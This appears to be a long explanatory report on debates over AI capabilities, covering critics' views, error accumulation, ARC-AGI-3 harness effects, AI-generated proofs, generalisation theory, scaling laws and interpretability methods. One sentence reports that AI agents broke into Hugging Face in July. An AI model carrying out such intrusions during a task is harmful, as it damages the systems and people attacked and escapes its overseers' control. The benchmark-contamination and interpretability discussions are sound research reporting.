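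Continued slow adoption would give only limited support to the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI comes to affect society, whatever the effects turn out to be. They call this "a very weak claim" and note that many readers find it almost tautological. Someone could accept this whole account and still expect AI research to accelerate sharply in 2027. Their bolder claims are that people working with AI will keep pace with AI working alone, and that companies will adopt adequate controls in time. Surveys of how many firms use AI cannot test either of these claims.

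## The view that today's methods lack something essential

Narayanan hypothesizes that today's models cannot find better ways of representing a problem while they work on it. Several well-known researchers are much surer that something is missing, and think that making language models larger will not supply it. They disagree about what is missing, so a result that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

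### What they think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks today's methods lack a model of the physical world. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In October he said that no robot can match what a 10-year-old can do without training. He added that no car can drive itself everywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he thinks next-word prediction works well for coding and mathematics because those sequences are predictable, while most of the real world is not.

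LeCun supports this with a comparison reported in Kiến Thức's Vietnamese news article *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the child's eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes. So the child has taken in at least as much data as the model, almost none of it text. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind receive almost none of it yet still grow up to reason normally. The comparison shows that text is not the only way to learn about the world, but it doesn't show how much a model can learn about the world from text.

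AMI Labs is building world models with a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design first turns a scene into a compact list of numbers, which leaves out most of that detail, and then predicts the list for the next scene. If the model also takes an action as input, a robot can use it to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

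Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and become unreliable on cases that differ more from it. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in ordinary computer programs.

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so he gives a model little credit for a high score if it has practised on millions of examples. In 2024 he said on a podcast that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models were absorbing the money for other research (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). His view of the models improved once they began to reason through problems before answering.

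Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, holds the mildest version of this view. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away. His main complaint was that models lack continual learning. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it does not get better at a job by doing it, the way a new employee would. Karpathy expected researchers to fix this eventually, probably while still using language models. A few months later he said that agents were writing about 80% of his code.

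### Do mistakes accumulate?

LeCun has also offered a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. A model produces its output one token at a time. Suppose that each step has a probability e of an error that takes the answer off course, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all n steps succeed is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

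The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a system that can never recover from an error. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54", then rereads the line and changes it to 56, still reaches the right answer. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing the damage. The proportion of time it spends off course then settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, however long the task is.

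| Error rate of 1% a step | Right at step 10 | Right at step 100 | Right at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake is ever repaired | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| The system catches 90% of mistakes at once and the rest never | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| The system has a 20% chance of repair at every later step | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Catching most mistakes immediately only lets a system handle tasks ten times longer. To escape the exponential decline, it needs repeated chances to find its mistakes and a way to undo them. Programming often provides both, because a failed test reveals the bug and the programmer can restore an earlier version. A model that misremembers a date may get no signal that anything is wrong. The best model in November scored 54 on a test of factual recall and invented answers that runs from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*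 (2026). A self-driving car cannot undo a collision. Karpathy, drawing on his years at Tesla, says each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

### The Apple puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason at length before answering. Many readers took it as proof that the models could not really reason. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying people across a river.

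On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to zero beyond some level of difficulty. Just before that point they began to reason less, although they had not reached the limit on output length. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Marcus pointed out that an AI program had solved that puzzle in 1957.

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known rebuttal with help from Claude, and later said he had meant it partly as a joke. It still made some good points. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, and the Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. For the tallest towers, the complete list of moves was too long for the models to print. When Lawsen asked for a short program to generate the moves, the models wrote it correctly.

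The limit on output cannot explain everything, because accuracy had already collapsed at about ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. Accumulated error might explain that earlier collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake will finish seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the drop can look like a sudden failure of reasoning.

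The river puzzle result is harder to dismiss. One model made around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four before going wrong in a river crossing that can be solved in eleven. The Apple researchers suspected that the model's training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle, an explanation that fits Marcus's view.

In November 2025 a team at the technology company Cognizant used a small, cheap model to complete a tower of 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Their software asked the model for each move separately, several times over, and accepted an answer only when the model had given it sufficiently more often than any other. So engineers can control accumulated error even with a weak model. But the team told the model which strategy to use, so the result is little evidence of whether it could have found one itself.

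### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to find a strategy. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. A player enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best model in March scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% under different conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

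The score reflects both whether a player finishes the games and how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. Taking more actions lowers the score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The conditions differed in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes its moves back and determines what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game again on every turn from only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older record instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public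 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long records, much as OpenAI's own products do. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the standard harness.

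Many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage did the same. With the standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The higher figure is still legitimate, because a person playing the games remembers her plan between moves, and a harness that discards the model's plan partly measures the effect of losing it. The standard harness is the better test for comparing companies, though the adapter is closer to showing what Astra can do in use.

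Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that people would still need fewer actions than machines, even in games that a machine could finish. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles, so Astra has not necessarily beaten the best human players.

Astra also built something very like a world model. It invented a shorthand for recording where the objects were and what each control did. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote programs to find a route through a maze and track moving guards, then checked its predictions against what happened. Marcus could fairly call a neural network that writes and runs programs the hybrid he has been asking for, but its developers built it without giving up on language models.

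ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Each game has a fixed goal and always responds the same way to the same action, which is not true of an untidy kitchen. A defender of Karpathy's position could add that the adapter's memory lasts for only one game and the network itself does not change. Chollet's view has held up less well, because he helped design the test to expose a weakness in learning, and that weakness has mostly gone.

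### What AI has proved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%.

Those two figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Other benchmarks have worse flaws. In February OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Faulty checks make models look worse than they are and leaked problems make them look better,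 but these effects may not cancel out.

The answer to an unsolved problem can't have leaked into an AI system's training data. On 8 September, OpenAI released what it called a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's internal system proved that it can. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step.

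Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, but the result is not yet an accepted prize solution. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean can verify that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one.

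On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted claimed proofs of two famous conjectures. One, written with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, is another attempt at Navier–Stokes. In the other, Alpöge says that he and Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers thin out along the number line. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the two teams has reported confirming that the code states the right problems. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard is still 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof is correct.

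How original these proofs are matters more to this dispute than who collects the prizes. Mathematicians working on results close to OpenAI's had used its coding product, Codex, for months, including on unpublished drafts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence proving that their private work had trained the model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents looked at those mathematicians' data, but at first it could not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models.

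Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, provides a clearer case. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, the model completed an enormous amount of work in a direction that a person had already found. He sees no such foundation for the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", and in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

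### Which predictions have failed

LeCun made one of the clearest failed predictions. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly little more than a year later. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but there has been little sign of one in the results since.

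LeCun now treats coding and mathematics as exceptions because they are predictable. It would be more accurate to call them checkable, since "predictable" is a poor description of a proof that nobody had found in 90 years. A computer can reject wrong attempts, so developers can train a model on its successes and let it try thousands of times. If checkable work is the exception, AI should also keep improving at the checkable parts of AI research, as Narayanan expects, even without a physical world model.

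Much research is harder to check, including the two open-ended projects from Kirgis and colleagues in which the original researchers rejected the agents' results. Those agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Both models are older than Astra, and nobody has published the same test with a newer model.

LeCun's prediction about the physical world has held up best, although some evidence now challenges it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But the robot still fails about once in 25 attempts, in a setting that manufacturers make as predictable as possible. That is far short of the ability of a 10-year-old to clear a table in an unfamiliar house.

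LeCun also concludes that there is no need to worry about AI causing human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded". But a system can lack something essential to general intelligence and still do serious harm. For example, agents broke into Hugging Face in July despite having every gap that LeCun describes.

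A capable household robot would count heavily against LeCun's view if a descendant of today's language models controlled it, and in his favour if it ran on a design like his own. One could test Karpathy's complaint by giving an AI system a job for several months and seeing whether it improves as a new employee would, without anyone retraining it. A proof of the mass gap would surprise Witten and be good evidence of new mathematical ideas. Marcus has gone further than most and bet money on his own list of ten tasks. He wagered against Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing anything and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. AI already looks close to managing another, turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a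 form that software can check.

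## Why trained networks generalise

Gary Marcus expects neural networks to become unreliable on cases that differ too much from their training data. Researchers would need a theory of generalisation to say how much is too much, and they do not have a complete one. They still disagree about the easier question of why a trained network works on new cases of the same kind as its training data.

### The guarantee that failed

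Statistical learning theory, which is decades older than today's networks, offers guarantees of roughly this form:

test error ≤ training error + √(complexity / number of examples)

Test error is the proportion of mistakes on new cases. Complexity measures how many different patterns of answers a model could fit. The reasoning behind the formula is sound. A curve with 20 adjustable numbers can pass through 20 arbitrary points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve has captured the rule behind them.

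The usual measures of a neural network's complexity are at least roughly as large as its number of parameters. With a million parameters and 50,000 training images, the square root of their ratio is √20, or about 4.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is true but puts no useful limit on the error.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that many of the obvious measures of complexity cannot explain why trained networks generalise. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and aeroplanes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a dog might be labelled an aeroplane, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The networks fitted more than 99% of the training labels both times.

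| Network | Parameters per training image | Square-root term | Test error, true labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 24 | 4.9 | 49% | 89% |
| Small AlexNet | 28 | 5.3 | 24% | 90% |
| Small Inception | 33 | 5.7 | 14% | 90% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate. The networks had memorised the random labels and learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels with its settings unchanged.

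The two runs used the same architecture, number of parameters and training procedure. An explanation based only on those three things therefore predicts the same gap between training error and test error in both runs, but for Inception the gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation must also take into account the data, or the particular function the network learned from it. The classical term also ranks these three networks backwards, since it is largest for the one that generalises best.

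Developers often constrain networks during training by penalising large parameters, switching off random units or training on altered copies of images. These methods, called regularisation, help networks generalise but are not the main reason they do. The table's figures come from runs without regularisation. On ImageNet, removing it lowered test accuracy by 18 points to 59.8%, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

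Networks can also memorise and learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks memorised the wrong ones and still learned the pattern in the rest, though less well as the proportion of wrong labels rose.

### Bigger networks and longer training

Statistics textbooks used to teach that test error falls as a model grows and then rises again once the model is flexible enough to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues pointed out that if the model keeps growing past the size at which it can fit every training example, test error often falls a second time. They called this pattern double descent.

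Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then showed the same effect in modern networks. They trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 after making 15% of the labels wrong. As the networks grew wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which a network could only just fit all the labels, and then fell again. The effect was much weaker when the labels were clean.

A simpler model shows why there is a peak. Suppose that the right answer is a weighted sum of 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, and that a statistician has n = 500 examples and uses only p of the features. If several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, she takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let u be the share of the signal in the features she leaves out. Her average test error, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, is then

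u(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p below n − 1

(1 − u)(1 − n/p) + u(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p above n + 1

| Features used | Signal spread evenly over all 1,000 | 80% of the signal in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| 490 | 28 | 6.0 |
| 750 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 490 features, there is almost no freedom in choosing the weights, so they have to take extreme values to fit the influence of the omitted features. With 1,000, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and it is possible to choose one with small weights. Using all the features works best when the signal is spread evenly across them, but a model with 50 features does much better when those 50 carry most of the signal. Whether a bigger model is better therefore depends on how the data are structured.

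Longer training can also make a network generalise unexpectedly. In 2022 a team at OpenAI trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the possible problems. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of those right but failed on the other half, as if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after close to a million steps it also solved nearly all of the unseen problems, an effect they called grokking.

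An evaluator who stopped after 10,000 steps would have misjudged what this network could learn. Researchers later analysed the inner workings of a network trained on modular addition and found that a general method had been forming well before its test score improved. Grokking is clearest on small artificial tasks that a network repeats thousands of times. Language models see much of their text only once or a few times, so it is unclear how often they learn this way.

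### A preference for simple solutions

These results have something in common: of the many functions that fit the data, training favours some over others. The earlier problem in which an input of 2 should give 6 makes this visible if the function has three parameters:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x²

If all three parameters start at zero, gradient descent moves them in the fixed proportion 1 : 2 : 4, because those are the values of 1, x and x² when x is 2. It stops at about 0.29, 0.57 and 1.14. This solution differs from both "multiply by three" and "square it and add two", and it has the smallest sum of squared parameters of all the perfect fits. For an input of 5, it gives 31.7.

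The training procedure leads to small parameters in any linear model of this kind when it starts from zero, even though nobody programmed it to. Zhang and colleagues noted this, but warned that it does not explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

Networks with several layers also learn some patterns before others. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed this mathematically in 2014 for networks whose units only multiply and add. Under some simplifying assumptions, the strength u that the network gives to a pattern grows at a rate proportional to u(s − u), where s is the pattern's strength in the data. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as u approaches s. A pattern ten times as strong takes roughly a tenth of the time to learn. In one of Saxe's illustrations, a network learning about living things separates animals from plants before it separates birds from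 fish.

In experiments, ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first. Broad patterns are more likely than narrow ones to hold in new data, which is probably part of why networks generalise. But the exact result applies to networks far simpler than any that companies use.

### Old mathematics or a new science

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks that much of the mystery comes from ignoring existing mathematics. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends using a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In the three-parameter example, a developer could add a small penalty that weights θ₁ ten times as heavily as θ₀, and θ₂ a hundred times as heavily. The function still fits its one data point almost exactly, but it now gives about 11.5 instead of 31.7 for an input of 5.

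Wilson reproduces several of the supposed oddities of deep learning in simple models. A polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, and a penalty that rises with the power, fits simple data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fits noisy image labels perfectly and still generalises fairly well. A simple linear model shows double descent.

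His formal argument uses a different guarantee:

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples, P is the weight someone gave this function before seeing the data, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If simple functions get more weight, P is roughly 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits in the smallest file that can store the trained network. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

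With 50,000 images, the added term is below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. If it compressed to one kilobyte, the formula would guarantee a test error at most about 24 percentage points above the training error. Each random label carries 3.3 bits of information, so a network that has memorised all 50,000 cannot be compressed below about 166,000 bits. The added term is then at least 1.07, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee. Unlike the classical formula, it can therefore give different results for the two runs.

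According to Wilson, researchers have obtained informative guarantees of this type for models with billions of parameters. These guarantees apply to a network after training, but they do not explain why training produced a network that compresses well. Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* still lists which solutions gradient descent actually favours as an open problem.

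Simon and colleagues accept that training is biased towards simple functions and want to work out how. They call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics", because it would describe how a network's parameters move, much as physics describes how objects move. They offer five lines of evidence for it.

Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as Saxe's. Others become easier to analyse if theorists assume that each layer has infinitely many neurons. The behaviour of these networks then depends on how the starting parameters are scaled. With one scaling, the parameters barely change during training, and the network combines features it had from the start. Theorists call this lazy training. With another scaling, the network learns new features, as real networks do.

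Training also follows simple laws that nobody designed. In the original one-parameter example, each step multiplies the remaining distance from the answer by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate and 8 is the curvature of the error. A learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance, but any rate above 0.25 makes it grow. For a given learning rate, then, the distance shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η. When a network trains on all its data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there.

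The most useful evidence comes from work on the learning rate and other settings that developers choose before training. Theorists worked out how to scale these settings with a network's width, so developers can tune them on a small model with less compute and use nearly the same values on a large one. Differently built networks also often learn similar things. Two image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. Researchers have also found that the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve, although this depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

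Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the case for learning mechanics in April 2026 and thought the approach had lowered the field's ambitions. A decade earlier, theorists had hoped to explain why trained networks generalise. Learning mechanics aims mainly to predict averages over training and does not try to recover the procedure a particular network has learned. Its best practical result was the rule for scaling settings, which engineers could also have found by experiment or with a toy model. Chan doubted that learning mechanics would amount to a theory of deep learning even if all of it worked.

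A few days later he partly changed his mind. He read further and learned that the scaling rule, which he had thought of as one brilliant researcher's achievement, grew out of years of work on how signals pass through very wide networks. That work had made predictions that later experiments confirmed. He concluded that he had been too harsh on the field, but he still thought the stronger claim, that it had a theory of why networks generalise and which features they learn, was far from established.

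Telgarsky's account shows how large the gap is between what theorists have proved and what happens in practice. Theorists would like to prove that real training needs fewer examples than lazy training. They have done so for a two-layer network whose task is to multiply two of its inputs, but the proof fails if the task involves three inputs or if the network starts from the usual random parameters.

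The three positions conflict less than they appear to. Wilson describes the properties a network must have to generalise, Simon and colleagues study how training might produce such a network, and Lawrence Chan mainly questions how much their answer would explain. Zhao's book-length survey, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the field as a set of partly overlapping explanations, each with its own assumptions.

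### What scaling laws predict

Developers have something that works without a full theory. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted the results of more than 400 training runs to this scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants. The researchers estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

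Ten times as many parameters divides the middle term by 10 to the power 0.34, which leaves about 46% of it. The effect on the total is much smaller:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Middle term | Data term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.89 |

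The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% in the second row to 15.1% in the third. With the same 1.4 trillion tokens, L could not fall below 1.85, however many parameters the model had.

The first two rows show a test of DeepMind's scaling analysis. The company had already built Gopher when the analysis implied that a smaller model trained on more data would make better use of about the same computing power. DeepMind then trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on most benchmarks. The exact constants in the analysis are less certain, because researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got noticeably different values.

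Nobody knows why the error follows a law of this shape or what determines the exponents. Simon and colleagues mention several possible explanations, including the geometry of the data and the distribution of patterns within it, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings.

### Why average error does not predict abilities

L is an average over trillions of tokens, and most dangerous or valuable abilities affect very few of them. Suppose a laboratory technique matters for one token in a million, and a model goes from predicting those tokens very badly, with an error of 5, to predicting them perfectly, with an error of 0. L would fall by only 0.000005, which is about 9,000 times smaller than the difference between the last two rows of the table.

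Smooth averages can also hide abrupt changes. In one proposed explanation of scaling laws, a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with those needed most often in the data. If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k¹·³⁴, the error left after n skills is proportional to about 1/n⁰·³⁴. The network acquires each skill suddenly, but the total error still follows a smooth curve with the exponent that DeepMind measured. The explanation is simplified, but it shows that particular abilities can change unexpectedly even when L follows a reliable trend.

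Researchers have disputed whether such surprises occur ever since Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" in 2022. These are abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

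In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps often come from the way researchers keep score. If an answer has ten tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is the accuracy on each token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each token | Score on ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right one seems to rise suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the improvement was much smoother.

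A sharp jump in a score need not mean a sharp change inside the model. But a near miss is often useless in practice. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a jump in complete successes can matter greatly even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Giving partial credit helps forecasters only if somebody has chosen the right task and measured it on smaller models in advance. It also does not remove every jump. In grokking, a network's test accuracy can rise sharply long after its training accuracy has levelled off.

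Post-training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that no scaling law for L describes.

### What a better theory would predict

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, and one of the two most relevant to this dispute is to define exactly what "simple" means. It might mean the shortest program, the smallest circuit or the smallest parameters, and these can favour different functions. In the three-parameter example, two reasonable preferences gave outputs of 31.7 and 11.5 for the same input.

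The other is a theory of data. If every possible labelling of the data were equally likely, no learning method could beat guessing on new cases, so networks must be exploiting structure that real data share. Researchers know some of that structure. For example, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and images contain similar patterns at different scales. Researchers do not know which of these regularities a network needs or how to measure them before training.

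Simon and colleagues think the decisive test of a theory of scaling would be using it to predict the exponents in advance. A research team would measure a dataset and a network design, publish values for a and b, and only then train the models. To be useful, the prediction would have to hold for kinds of data the team had not used to develop the theory, and be more accurate than a simple extrapolation from smaller models.

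Companies and governments would need more than that. They would want a prediction, with a stated margin of error, of the size and training data at which a model will first be able to carry out a named task. They would also want to know where it will fail. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard problem as one in which new cases come from the same process that produced the training data. Marcus's objection is about cases that come from a different process, so a theory that completely solved the standard problem could still leave his objection unanswered.

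## Whether a model's workings can be read

A developer who cannot predict what training will produce can still examine the finished network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its parts. Simon and colleagues call this work the biology of deep learning, and they call their own approach, learning mechanics, its physics.

Researchers study a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a particular input. They look in the activations for features, which are things the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. They also look for circuits, the connected parts that combine features into new ones, and for the algorithm that the circuits carry out together.

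The small network that learned modular addition has all three. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed it and found that it adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Adding them gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The network's features were positions on circles like this, and its circuits combined the angles. But the network performed only one task, and a frontier model performs a great many.

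### Building a dictionary of features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer, a list of numbers h for each token. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list of strengths, z, one for each candidate feature. It then rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions in those strengths. If ĥ is the rebuilt copy, training minimises

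‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and h is (3, 4). Two features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuild h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 5. The total strength is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the second term favours the single feature.

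The result is a dictionary of unlabeled directions. To label a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest and guess what they have in common. They then test the guess by changing the feature's strength. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Such a test is better evidence than the passages alone, because a feature can accompany a topic without affecting what the model writes.

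### Reading unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids the guesswork by starting from words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, depends on how a language model passes information along. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. After the last layer, a fixed table, W, converts the list into a score for each possible next token.

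The researchers calculate how a small change to the list at an earlier layer would alter the final list, both for that token and for later ones. They average the answer over a thousand texts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one text. This gives a table, J, for each layer. For a new activation h, and leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the lens is then

word scores = W J h

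The highest-scoring words form a short list of what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether "spider" matters, the researchers measure how far the activation points along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts and leave everything else alone. They tried such swaps on many tasks:

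| Task | Swap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the legs of the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a rhyme for "night" | fight → light | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
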